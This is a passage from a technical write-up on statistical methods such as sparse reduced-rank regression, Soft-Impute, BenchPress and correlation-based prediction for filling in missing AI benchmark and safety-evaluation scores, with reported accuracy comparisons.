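The safety layer needs one coefficient, whereas a third factor without sparsity needed 65 in the table of 30 features and 40 evaluations. But a small layer comes late in the sequence. *Statistically Guided Divide-and-Conquer for Sparse Factorization of Large Matrix* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is a disadvantage, because errors in the earlier layers remain in the scores as extra noise. Its theory therefore requires a heavier penalty at each step. The paper also analyses a parallel version, which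 starts from a rough estimate of all the layers and refits each one after subtracting the others. This version avoids the build-up of errors but depends on a good first estimate.

### Shrinking rank and features together

Instead of choosing a penalty and a rank, Chakraborty and colleagues give every weight a probability distribution centred on zero and update it with the data. They allow as many factors as there are evaluations. The weight of feature $k$ in factor $h$ has the prior

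$$b_{kh} \sim N(0,\; s_{kh}^2\, t_h^2)$$

The scales $s_{kh}$ and $t_h$ each have a half-Cauchy distribution, which favours small values but has a very long tail. All the weights in factor $h$ share $t_h$. If the data do not support the factor, $t_h$ comes out close to zero and all the factor's weights shrink towards zero, which lowers the rank. Each weight also has its own scale, $s_{kh}$, so one feature can keep a large weight while the factor's other weights shrink. This prior on the weights is called the horseshoe prior. The loadings have an ordinary normal prior, so this version selects features and rank but does not identify evaluations unrelated to the rest.

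The fitting algorithm draws many plausible coefficient matrices, and their spread gives an interval around each coefficient. None of the draws contains exact zeros, so a second step finds a row-sparse matrix whose predictions are close to those of the average draw. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the rank by counting the singular values of the fitted scores that exceed the largest singular value of the residuals. For the least-squares fit of the four models, this threshold is about 3.5. The safety factor's singular value is 4, just high enough that the factor would be kept, whereas the previous section's threshold of 6.3 removed it.

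In simulations with 100 observations, 200 features, 30 responses and a true rank of 3, the method estimated the rank as 3.0 on average. Sparse partial least squares averaged 7.9 and had more than three times the prediction error. But estimating the rank correctly did not guarantee better predictions. With 500 features and 10 responses, sparse partial least squares estimated the rank as 9.7 yet had a lower prediction error, 0.15 compared with 0.22.

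### How much selection helps

One of Bunea and colleagues' datasets, which has roughly the shape of a table of AI models, covers 62 patients with HIV, 13 scores on cognitive tests and 235 features, including measurements from brain scans. Reduced-rank regression found one factor and used all 235 features to build it. With row sparsity added, the method still found one factor but used only 10 features. This reduced the mean squared error on the 30% of patients held out for testing from 192.9 to 138.4, or by 28%. The result comes from one split with about 19 test patients, so the true gain could be quite different. A second dataset, from a paper mill, had only nine features, and dropping three of them reduced the error by 7%.

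Their simulations show how often the method selects the right features. Fifteen features mattered in both of these designs.

| | 30 observations, 100 features, 10 responses | 100 observations, 25 features, 25 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error, row sparsity only | 206 | 18.1 |
| Error, rank restriction only | 485 | 11.9 |
| Error, both | 138 | 8.3 |
| Relevant features missed, both | 36% | 0% |
| Irrelevant features included, both | 10% | 1% |

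Combining the two restrictions predicted best in both designs. With 30 observations, however, it missed about a third of the relevant features, and nearly half of the features it selected were irrelevant. These figures are optimistic because Bunea and colleagues tuned the penalty on 10,000 extra observations. A variant tuned without them had an error of 169 in the smaller design and missed 45% of the relevant features. A table with 84 models and 30 features is closer to the larger design, but the features of AI models are correlated, unlike the simulated features, which were almost uncorrelated.

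### Interchangeable features and unstable selection

Suppose release date and compute were perfectly correlated and their coefficients should add up to 4. The lasso penalty is the same whether the coefficients are 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2, so the choice between the two features is arbitrary. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, noise largely determines the choice. If a developer's models are all large and recent, the feature identifying that developer is a third candidate.

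The elastic net adds a small ridge penalty to the lasso. This favours the even split, because $2^2 + 2^2$ is half of $4^2$. Kharratzadeh and Coates prove that when two features have weights of the same sign in a recipe, the gap between the weights is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. Identical features therefore get identical weights. Goto and colleagues object that shrinking all coefficients uniformly ignores how the features vary together. Their method shrinks less along the directions in which the features vary most, and can do this separately within groups of related features, such as all the columns that describe a developer.

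Picking the wrong one of two correlated features may not hurt the predictions much. *Adaptive Estimation in Two-way Sparse Reduced-rank Regression* (Ma, Ma and Sun, 2014) reports simulations with 30 observations and 100 features, in which the correlation between neighbouring features was raised from 0.1 to 0.9. The error in the coefficients roughly doubled, from 0.0048 to 0.0094, yet the prediction error fell from 1.46 to 1.18. But this holds only while the features stay correlated. For a small model released today, the release date suggests a high score and the size suggests a low one, so the prediction depends on which feature the regression kept.

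Different methods can also give very different results on the same data. Chakraborty and colleagues compared three on measurements of 542 yeast genes, with 106 features and 18 responses. The methods selected 33, 48 and 69 features, and estimated ranks of 1, 8 and 4. Earlier work had confirmed that 21 of the features mattered, and the methods found 14, 14 and 16 of these. A table of 84 models has less than a sixth as many rows. Any list of features selected from such a table is one of several that would fit about equally well. An analyst can check this by refitting the regression to random subsets of the models and counting how often each feature is selected.

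### When an evaluation loads on nothing

A zero loading can mean that an evaluation is unrelated to a factor, or that there was too little data to detect the connection. In the low-correlation version of Ma and colleagues' simulation, 10 of 50 responses depended on the features, and the effects were weak. Their method kept 8.6 responses on average, so it usually discarded at least one that depended on the features.

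Chen and colleagues' theory gives an idea of how large an effect has to be. For the first layer, they set the penalty slightly above

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(pq)}{n}}$$

With 84 models, 30 features and 40 evaluations, this is about $0.82\sigma$. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 5 points and the features are uncorrelated, the penalty removes any effect smaller than about 4 points either way. The regression could therefore miss an eight-point gap that safety training causes between trained and untrained models. The theoretical penalty is conservative, and cross-validation may well select a lighter one. But among 1,200 coefficients, noise alone can produce an apparent effect of about 2 points, so a method that treats all coefficients alike cannot detect effects much smaller than that without also fitting noise. With only 20 models, both figures would double.

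Knowing which feature to test lowers the threshold considerably. With safety training as the only candidate feature, it was just $0.11\sigma$. An analyst can use such knowledge in Mishra and colleagues' method by exempting chosen features from the penalty, so that they always stay in the regression. For a safety evaluation, the exempt feature could be whether a model had safety training.

If an evaluation does end up with no loadings, the predicted score is simply the column's average. The prediction for model $i$ on evaluation $j$ is

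$$\hat y_{ij} = \bar y_j + x_i B a_j^\top$$

where $\bar y_j$ is the average score, $x_i$ is the model's row of features and $a_j$ is the evaluation's row of loadings. When $a_j$ is zero, only the average is left. In the four-model example, every predicted safety score would then be 0, although the actual scores run from −3 to +3. Whether real safety evaluations have loadings near zero is an empirical question, but software that fills in the table will print the average in either case. The analyst therefore has to check the loadings, and mark such a cell as having no prediction specific to the model.

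## Fitting with missing cells and filling in a new model's row

The regressions described so far need a score from every older model on every evaluation. Public tables of AI model scores are far from complete, so the fitting method must handle missing values.

Deleting every model that has a gap can leave very little data. The largest complete block that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could find in their matrix had seven models at ten benchmarks and six at 13. Deletion can also remove most of a much fuller table. *Leveraging mixed and incomplete outcomes via reduced-rank modeling* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2018) analysed 44 health outcomes for 3,988 elderly Americans, with 20.2% of the outcomes missing. If those gaps fell independently of each other, the expected number of people with all 44 outcomes would be about 0.2. Real gaps cluster, so a few people would probably remain, but nearly all of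 the data would be lost.

Another option is to fill each gap with the column's average and treat the table as complete. This weakens every relationship between columns, because the filled-in values don't vary with the other columns. If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.9, and each has scores for a random 23.3% of models, independently of the other, mean-filling reduces the correlation to about 0.9 × 0.233, or 0.21. The average can also be a poor guess. If testers ran a benchmark mostly on frontier models, its average is far too high for a small model.

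### Counting only the observed cells

The standard solution is to leave the gaps empty and judge the fit only where there is a score. If $\Omega$ is the set of observed cells, the squared error becomes

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} (y_{ij} - \hat y_{ij})^2$$

The masked loss measures error only on cells with published scores, so predictions for missing cells don't affect it. It includes every published score, even when a model has only a few.

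The masked loss alone can't determine the missing values, since any number in an empty cell fits equally well. The low rank, the sparsity and the penalties from the previous sections make it possible to estimate them. A rank-two table with 84 rows and 133 columns has 2(84 + 133 − 2) = 430 free parameters, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos had 2,604 scores, about six for each parameter.

### Features and factors in one formula

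Reduced-rank regression leaves any factor that the recorded features don't predict in the error term. Giving such factors a term of their own produces a formula that uses both sources of information:

$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + x_i c_j + u_i v_j^\top + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the level of evaluation $j$, $x_i$ is model $i$'s row of features, and $c_j$ is column $j$ of the coefficient matrix $C$. The row $u_i$ contains the model's values on the remaining factors, $v_j$ contains the evaluation's loadings on them, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Dropping the factor term gives the regression of the previous sections, and dropping the feature term instead gives matrix completion, which fills in a table using only its own entries.

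Luo and colleagues point out that their regression becomes matrix completion when $X$ is the identity matrix, which gives each model its own yes-or-no feature. *Flexible Low-Rank Statistical Modeling with Missing Data and Side Information* (Fithian and Mazumder, 2018) treats regression and matrix completion together. It replaces the rank restriction with generalised versions of the nuclear norm, which makes the optimisation convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

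The split between the two terms is ambiguous because the factors can copy the features. The fit could assign compute's effect to $C$ or to $u_i$ without changing any prediction for the older models. The split matters for a new model with no scores, because its predictions have to come from its features. In the four-model example, high compute added 4 points on each capability benchmark. If the fit had assigned that effect to the factors, a prediction from the new model's features would miss all of it. A simple remedy is to fit the features first, subtract their predictions, and fit the factors only to what remains.

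Features can also have missing values, which the masked loss does not handle. In Luo and colleagues' data, 13.7% of the potential predictors' values were missing. They filled gaps in the few continuous predictors with averages and gave each yes-or-no predictor a third category for "missing", since a missing answer can be informative. An analyst could treat undisclosed model sizes similarly by adding a column that records whether the developer disclosed the size.

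### Percentage scores and the logit

The right-hand side of the formula can take any value, but a percentage has to stay between 0 and 100. A five-point gain also removes a larger share of the errors when the score is already high. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore fit their predictor, BenchPress, to transformed scores. The logit of a percentage $s$ is

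$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{100-s}$$

The logit maps 50% to 0, 90% to 2.20, 95% to 2.94 and 99% to 4.60. A rise from 50% to 55% therefore adds 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. After the transform, BenchPress standardises each column to an average of zero and a variance of one. It reverses both steps after making a prediction, and the inverse logit, $100/(1+e^{-x})$, always gives a number between 0 and 100. BenchPress leaves ratings with no fixed range, such as Elo scores from head-to-head comparisons, as they are.

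The logit suits tests of rare failures. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests complies with twice as many as one that refuses 99%, and the logit puts them 0.70 apart, more than three times the gap between 50% and 55%. However, the logit of exactly 0% or 100% is infinite, so the analyst has to move such scores slightly inwards first. The size of this adjustment is arbitrary, and a perfect score becomes 4.6 if the analyst moves it to 99% but 6.9 if they move it to 99.9%. Many models may score close to 0% or 100% on a behavioural safety evaluation, so this choice could influence the whole column. Adjusting by half a task is reasonable, and on a test with 110 tasks it turns 100% into 99.5%.

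It is less clear whether the logit transform improves predictions. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's validation tests, the same method had a median absolute error of 5.20 points with the transform and 5.95 without it. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that the transform did not help the selection methods the paper recommends.

### Reduced-rank regression with incomplete outcomes

Luo and colleagues fit the feature part of the formula with a masked loss, leaving the levels $\mu_j$ unpenalized and restricting the rank of $C$. The projection solution for complete tables no longer applies because each column now has scores from a different set of models, so they improve the coefficients in small steps. For ordinary continuous scores, each step works as follows.

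1. Predict every score from the current coefficients.
2. Take the residual, the actual score minus the prediction, in each observed cell, and write zero in each empty one.
3. Multiply the residuals by $X^\top$, add the result to $C$, and keep only the large singular values.
4. Update the column levels and the noise variances in a similar way.

The zeros in step 2 do less harm than column averages would. A zero residual treats the empty cell as equal to the current prediction, so the cell gives no reason to change the coefficients. Luo and colleagues also rescale the features beforehand so that no step overshoots and the total loss falls in every round.

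The method accepts yes-or-no outcomes and counts alongside continuous scores by replacing squared error with the likelihood appropriate to each. A safety column that records only whether a model crossed a danger threshold could therefore share factors with ordinary benchmark scores. *Reduced Rank Regression for Mixed Predictor and Response Variables* (2024) adds ordered categories, such as low, medium and high risk, and its algorithm performed the same as Luo and colleagues' in a simulation that both could handle. Mishra and colleagues also leave missing cells out of the likelihood in their layered sparse fit.

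In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, with 100 observations, 15 features and 20 outcomes of true rank two, deleting a random 20% of the outcome values raised their method's error for continuous outcomes from 0.052 to 0.078. Separate regressions had an error of 0.338 with nothing deleted. The method's advantage was smaller on the health data, where its average error for continuous outcomes was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for plain separate regressions and 0.70 for separate regressions with an elastic net penalty.

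Up to constants, their theoretical bound on the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of cells divided by the number of observed cells. For a table that is 23.3% full, the bound is 4.3 times as large as for a complete one.

### Soft-Impute

Matrix completion became popular through film recommendation, where the rows are viewers, the columns are films and the cells are ratings. The Netflix competition's table had 480,000 viewers, 18,000 films and ratings in 1.2% of the cells (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2009, *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices*). Tables of AI models are fuller but far smaller, so the same methods have much less data to learn from.

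Their algorithm, Soft-Impute, finds the table $Z$ that minimises the masked loss plus a nuclear-norm penalty:

$$\min_Z \; \tfrac12 \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} (y_{ij} - z_{ij})^2 + \lambda \sum_k d_k(Z)$$

Soft-Impute alternates between filling the gaps and refitting, as before, but soft-thresholds the singular values by $\lambda$ in each round. Mazumder and colleagues prove that this converges to the minimum. They start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it in steps, starting each fit from the previous answer. The Hard-Impute variant uses hard-thresholding instead. The procedure that Zeng and Papailiopoulos call Soft-Impute truncates to a fixed rank, so in this terminology it is Hard-Impute.

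Hard-Impute and Soft-Impute can give very different answers. In the three-by-three table from the start, eight cells were known and the rank-one pattern required 12 in the ninth. Hard-Impute with one factor starts from the column average of 7.5, moves to 8.5, 9.3 and 9.8 in its first three rounds, and reaches about 11.9 after twenty. Soft-Impute never reaches 12, however small the penalty, because it penalizes the sum of the singular values. That sum is 20.1 with 12 in the missing cell, but falls to its lowest possible value, 19.8, with 8.06. As the penalty shrinks, Soft-Impute therefore settles on 8.06 while matching the other eight cells almost perfectly.

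The missing cell was the strongest model's score on the evaluation with the largest loading, where shrinkage causes the largest error. The same could happen when a new frontier model lacks a dangerous-capability score. If the columns are centred, the penalty pulls the missing score towards the average of older models, which is too low for the new one. Mazumder and colleagues suggest re-estimating the singular values afterwards without the penalty. They also suggest using Soft-Impute's solution as the starting point for Hard-Impute, which can otherwise stop at a local optimum.

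### Alternating least squares with offsets

BenchPress fits the factors and the loadings directly. If the loadings were known, finding a model's factors would be an ordinary regression, with the loadings as the features and the model's scores as the responses. If the factors were known, the loadings would follow in the same way. Alternating least squares starts from random numbers and switches between the two problems until the answers settle. With a ridge penalty, the update for model $i$ is

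$$u_i^\top = (V_i^\top V_i + \lambda I)^{-1} V_i^\top r_i$$

where $V_i$ contains only the loadings of the benchmarks on which model $i$ has scores, and $r_i$ contains the corresponding residuals. Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, explain that the gaps turn the update into a separate ridge regression for each row, since each row has its own set of observed columns.

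This method is closely related to Soft-Impute. Among all the ways to split a table into factors and loadings, the smallest value of half the sum of their squares equals the table's nuclear norm, which Soft-Impute penalises. So if Soft-Impute's solution has no more factors than the analyst allows, it also solves the ridge-penalised factor problem, provided the squared error is scaled in the same way. But the alternating method can get stuck at other solutions. BenchPress runs it with two factors and a penalty of 0.1 from ten random starts, then averages the completed tables.

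Before looking for factors, BenchPress subtracts three averages: an overall level, an offset for each benchmark and an offset for each model. The columns already average zero after standardisation, so only the model's offset has any effect. The prediction for a standardised score is therefore

$$\hat x_{ij} = \bar x_i + u_i v_j^\top$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the model's average standardised score. The offset acts like an extra factor on which every benchmark has a loading of exactly one. This is a sensible default for capability benchmarks, which mostly rise together. For a safety evaluation unrelated to capability, it is the wrong default, and the other two factors have to cancel it. BenchPress can estimate how to cancel it only from the models that have a score on that evaluation, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept columns with as few as eight.

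### Predicting from correlations

Smola skips the factors and works with the correlations between benchmarks. Let $A$ be the benchmarks with a known score for the new model and $T$ the ones to predict. With standardised scores $z$ and an estimated correlation matrix $\hat R$, the prediction is

$$\hat z_T = \hat R_{TA}(\hat R_{AA} + \lambda I)^{-1} z_A$$

with a small ridge penalty of 0.01. This is the conditional mean of a multivariate normal distribution, the average value of the unknown scores given the known ones. The scores needn't be normal, though. With the true correlations and no penalty, the formula gives the linear prediction with the smallest expected squared error for any distribution that has those correlations. That is fortunate, because statistical tests reject normality for most benchmarks.

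Missing cells complicate the estimation of $\hat R$. The simplest method computes each correlation from the models that have both scores. Each pair of benchmarks then uses a different group of models, so the correlations may be inconsistent with each other. For example, if benchmark 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with both benchmark 1 and benchmark 3, then the correlation between 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62. The pairwise estimate could easily be 0.4, and no complete set of scores could produce that matrix. The alternative is expectation maximisation (EM), which fits one joint distribution to all the observed cells by alternating between estimating the missing values and updating the correlations.

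### A new model with no scores

On release day, a new model may have features but no scores. Nothing then distinguishes it from older models with the same features, so the best guess for its remaining factors is their average, which is zero. The ridge update also returns zero when there are no observed residuals. The prediction is then the column level plus the feature term, $\mu_j + x_i c_j$.

BenchPress has no feature term, so in this case it can predict only the typical score in each column. Two new models with the same features get the same predictions, even if one is far more dangerous.

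### A new model with seed scores

Developers usually publish some scores for a new model, and analysts can use these seed scores to estimate the model's factors. They first subtract the column levels and the feature predictions from the seed scores, then apply the ridge update to the residuals, keeping the loadings fixed at the values estimated from older models.

Take one factor and two capability benchmarks as seeds. Their loadings are 1.0 and 0.8, the new model beats its feature-based predictions by 1.0 and 0.6 standardised units, and the penalty is 0.36. The estimated factor is

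$$u = \frac{1.0 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.6}{1.0^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.36} = \frac{1.48}{2.00} = 0.74$$

Without the penalty, the estimate would be 0.90. The penalty allows for the chance that the model was lucky on these two tests. Multiplying the penalized estimate by each loading gives the change in each of the other predictions. A third capability benchmark with a loading of 0.9 goes up by 0.67, while a safety evaluation with a loading of 0.2 goes up by 0.15. If one unit is 15 points, these changes are about 10 and 2 points.

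The conditional mean gives the same answer if the factor has variance 1 and the noise in each seed score has variance 0.36, so the ridge penalty should be larger when the seed scores are noisier.

The prediction for the safety evaluation can still be imprecise even though it changes only slightly. If the evaluation's scores also have a variance of one, a loading of 0.2 means that the factor accounts for 0.2², or 4%, of that variance. Even if we knew the factor exactly, 96% of the variance in safety scores would remain unexplained, compared with 19% for the benchmark with a loading of 0.9.

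If these seeds' standardised scores were also 1.0 and 0.6, BenchPress's offset would instead raise the prediction for every other benchmark, including the safety evaluation, by their average, 0.8. The two factors would then have to remove most of that increase using only the seeds' deviations from the average, +0.2 and −0.2.

### Which seed scores are needed

Now suppose that safety evaluations share a second factor that the two capability benchmarks do not load on. The new model has also been tested on one safety evaluation and scored poorly, and the analyst wants to predict its score on another.

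| | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability seed A | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Capability seed B | 0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Safety seed | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Safety evaluation to predict | 0.2 | 0.9 | ? |

The capability seeds alone give an estimate of zero for the second factor and a predicted residual of +0.15, as before. Adding the safety seed, a single related test, changes the estimated factors to 0.70 and −0.91 and reverses the sign of the predicted residual, which becomes −0.68. Twenty more capability seeds with no loading on the second factor would have left its estimate at zero.

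With $r$ factors, the new model needs at least $r$ seed scores, and $r$ of their loading rows must be linearly independent. Two maths contests with proportional loadings therefore count as one seed, although using both averages out some noise. With too few independent rows, a regression without a penalty has no unique solution, and the software would report an error. Ridge regression gives no such warning, because it always produces an answer and sets any factor the seeds can't measure to zero.

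### Enough models on both columns

To estimate the loadings that relate a safety evaluation to a coding benchmark, the analyst also needs models with scores on both, or at least a chain of other benchmarks that connects them. If two columns of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix had average coverage and their gaps were independent, they would share between four and five models. Popular benchmarks share more than that, and rare ones often share fewer.

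So few shared models provide very little evidence about a relationship. With five shared models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99, assuming normally distributed scores. With 12 models, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94. Zeng and Papailiopoulos skip any pair of benchmarks with fewer than five shared models in their pairwise regressions, and leave the cell blank if no usable pair remains. BenchPress itself fills every cell, even when there is little evidence for the estimate. Smola calls a version of the BenchPress matrix, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, "estimation-limited" because too few models share scores to estimate its correlations well.

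The theory behind these methods requires a minimum number of scores and also limits how unevenly they can be spread across the matrix. Luo and colleagues assume that every cell has some minimum chance of being observed and that no row or column has far more scores than the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their matrix violates the usual assumption of evenly scattered gaps, because it has too many scores for popular models on popular benchmarks. For some cells the chance of being observed may be zero, for example when a developer never lets outsiders run a certain test. The formula still produces a number for such a cell, but only by assuming that the pattern in other developers' models also holds for this developer's models.

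### What the gaps may depend on

None of these fits models why scores are missing. Sportisse and colleagues describe the masked nuclear-norm fit as the classical approach for scores missing completely at random or missing at random. They also show that alternating between filling in the missing scores and refitting, as this method does, is a form of EM that maximises a penalised likelihood of the observed scores, so Rubin's conditions for ignoring why scores are missing apply to it.

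The missing-at-random assumption allows quite strong selection. Suppose testers run an expensive agent benchmark only on models with above-average scores on a cheap coding benchmark, and everyone's coding scores are in the table. Filling in the average agent score then overestimates the untested models. A regression of agent scores on coding scores still works, provided the same straight line holds for weak models, because selecting on coding scores doesn't change the line's slope.

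Pairwise correlations are less robust. If the true correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.8 and scores are normally distributed, the correlation among the tested models is only about 0.63, because those models cover a narrower range of ability. Pairwise correlations are generally safe only when scores are missing completely at random, whereas EM can correct for the selection by using the untested models' coding scores.

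When developers withhold bad safety results, the scores are missing not at random, and none of these methods is reliable. The masked loss has no term for a withheld score, so the column's level and loadings describe only the published results. The fit to the observed cells can still look good.

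## How accurately hidden benchmark scores have been recovered

Researchers test these methods by hiding known scores, predicting them from the rest of the table, and comparing the predictions with the hidden values. They usually judge the error against that of simply guessing the benchmark's average score, because an error of five points is good on a benchmark where models score from 10% to 90% but poor on one where they all score between 60% and 65%.

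### Hiding half of each model's scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on their own matrix of public scores. They hid half of each model's known scores, fitted it to the rest, and repeated this for 30 random splits. BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63 points, compared with 10.04 for column averages.

Some of that improvement comes from knowing which models are strong. A predictor that used each model's average standardised score as its prediction for every benchmark, with no factors and no logit transform, had a median error of 8.19 points. The rest of the improvement comes from the factors and, to a smaller extent, the transform.

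The models have 31 scores each on average, so BenchPress typically had about 15 scores to work from for the model it was predicting. A newly released model may have far fewer, which would make its missing scores harder to predict.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed parts of the data to see what the predictions depend on. The error for a benchmark rose when they deleted three quarters of its remaining scores, and also when they hid every other benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with it. Hiding all the benchmarks in the same category, such as the other maths tests, made no detectable difference. Accurate prediction therefore depends on having another well-measured benchmark whose scores correlate with the target's, whatever its subject. In a separate test on 23 popular benchmarks, the median error was 5.83 points when BenchPress was given only five models' scores on the benchmark,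 and 4.69 when it was given 20.

Many decisions depend on which of two models scores higher. BenchPress put pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% when their true scores were at least five points apart. It was less reliable at identifying the highest-scoring models, which matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation. When it filled in the hidden scores, the predicted top tenth of models on a benchmark contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

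### Five chosen benchmarks

With only five known scores per model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos reduced the median error to 3.93 points by choosing which benchmarks those scores came from. The five they chose, called probes, are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. When they limited their step-by-step search to a list of cheap benchmarks, the best five they found gave a median error of 4.55 points.

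These figures are too optimistic as a forecast for a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes by trying candidates on the same scores they then used to measure the error, and they warn against reading the result as a held-out estimate. They also counted the probe scores as predictions with zero error. Five probes for each of 84 models make up at most 420 of the 2,604 known scores, so up to 16% of the errors are automatically zero. At 16%, the reported median would be only about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

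### The same predictor on other tables

Zeng and Papailiopoulos reran BenchPress on an August 2026 update of their matrix and on two tables built from other collections, HELM (a leaderboard of many models run on the same tasks) and Every Eval Ever (a community repository of results).

| Table | Models × benchmarks | Share filled | Median error, BenchPress | Median error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
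| May 2026 matrix | 84 × 133 | 23.3% | 4.63 | 10.04 |
| August 2026 matrix | 129 × 253 | 15.0% | 4.43 | – |
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 56.9% | 2.87 | 4.12 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 × 498 | 7.7% | 2.89 | 7.00 |

The baseline is the column average for the May matrix and the column median for HELM and Every Eval Ever. BenchPress's errors on HELM and Every Eval Ever are almost the same, but it reduced the baseline's error by 59% on Every Eval Ever and by 30% on HELM, where guessing the column median was already within about four points half the time.

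The method also had the lowest median error on the August update, among 329 combinations of method, transform and settings. This is useful evidence because Zeng and Papailiopoulos had picked the method on the May matrix, where it came third by 0.01 points. But the two versions probably share many scores, so the update is only partly an independent test.

### Tests measured by squared error

Smola tested a different predictor, the one based on correlations between benchmarks, on eleven matrices. He repeatedly set aside a tenth of the models, estimated the correlations from the others, and predicted each held-out model's scores from its results on a few selected benchmarks. He measured accuracy by

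$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z - \hat z)^2}{\sum z^2}$$

where $z$ is a standardised score and $\hat z$ its prediction. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average of the older models. The table gives results for the four main matrices with five known benchmarks. A selection rule picked the five so that every other benchmark had a close substitute among them, and the last column shows what happened with five random ones.

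| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | Share filled | $R^2$, chosen five | $R^2$, random five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects of one knowledge test | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| MTEB, tasks for text-embedding models | 263 × 56 | 77.3% | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| MERGED, nine leaderboards pooled | 118 × 114 | 31.2% | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| Early version of the BenchPress matrix | 83 × 49 | 33.8% | 0.053 | 0.120 |

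With the chosen benchmarks, $R^2$ on the other seven matrices ranged from 0.475 to 0.844. An $R^2$ of 0.919 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.28 standard deviations, and an $R^2$ of 0.614 corresponds to an error of 0.62. On the early BenchPress matrix, the error was 0.97 standard deviations, barely better than predicting the average score.

The number of models explains much of the difference in accuracy. When Smola trained on only a tenth of the models, $R^2$ on MMLU fell only from 0.919 to 0.918, because about 545 models were still left. On MERGED, a tenth is about 12 models, and $R^2$ fell from 0.614 to 0.137.

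An analyst who looks only at the fitted correlations could easily miss such a failure. Smola calculated what $R^2$ would be if the estimated correlations were exactly right, using five benchmarks chosen to maximise that figure. On MMLU the calculation gave 0.921, and the actual figure was 0.920. On the early BenchPress matrix it gave 0.756, but the actual figure was −0.085, which is worse than guessing the average. Both the BenchPress correlations and the 0.756 estimate were based on the same few models.

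Smola's near-zero $R^2$ and Zeng and Papailiopoulos's median error of 4.63 points are compatible. Smola's version of the matrix had fewer than half as many benchmarks. He gave his predictor at most five scores for a held-out model, and often fewer, because many models had no score on some of the selected benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave theirs about 15. The two results also use different measures, and a few very large errors can greatly lower $R^2$ while barely changing the median error.

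### Whether more flexible predictors do better

More complex methods have mostly not beaten these simple ones. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison, a small neural network had a median percentage error of 9.65%, against 7.77% for BenchPress. They also adapted observational scaling laws, an earlier method by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues that summarises each model by its results on a fixed set of benchmarks. The adapted version had a median error of 5.94 points, perhaps because it ignores a model's scores outside that set.

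Smola found that low-rank matrix completion was not significantly better than his correlation-based predictor when both used the benchmarks chosen by his preferred rule. TabImpute, a neural network trained in advance to fill in tables, was far worse.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* introduces MatrixFormer, a successor to TabImpute that gives a more encouraging result. MatrixFormer is a neural network with about 78 million parameters. Its developers trained it on more than a million artificial tables with missing cells, most of them built from a limited number of factors. It treats every cell as a unit of input and combines information along rows and columns in turn. For each missing cell, it produces a probability distribution and uses the mean as its prediction. Users can apply it to a new table without fitting anything.

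Its developers compared it with Smola's predictor on his four main matrices. The table shows each predictor's root-mean-square error, in standard deviations, when both were given a held-out model's available scores on the same 15 selected benchmarks.

| Matrix | MatrixFormer | Correlation-based predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| MTEB | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MERGED | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 0.907 | 1.179 |

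MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables and about equally well or slightly worse on the two fuller ones. This makes sense because it learns general patterns of tables in training, which help most when the table itself contains little information. With thousands of complete rows, as in MMLU, the correlations are already accurate. Safety results are sparse, so the gains on sparse tables are relevant to them, but an error of 0.907 standard deviations is still large. The comparison did not include BenchPress's own method, so it is unclear whether that method or MatrixFormer is better on a sparse table.

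A general-purpose language model can make these predictions too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models that had results on the missing benchmark. With all names replaced by labels, GPT-5.5's median error was 4.70 points, almost the same as BenchPress's. With real names, the error fell to 3.50. Real names let GPT-5.5 use information from its training data about each developer and benchmark, which is legitimate, but they also let it reproduce the hidden score if that score was in the data. The test can't separate these two effects. An evaluation that nobody has run has no score to reproduce, so the error may be higher than 3.50.

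### Why estimates of the rank differ

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors for BenchPress because that number gave the lowest error on hidden scores, both with and without the logit transform. The number varies across other tables. Smola applied SVD to standardised scores and needed two factors, or principal components, to explain 90% of the variance in MMLU, six in MTEB and eight in MERGED. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite two earlier results. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' scores on 27 HELM tasks, while David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

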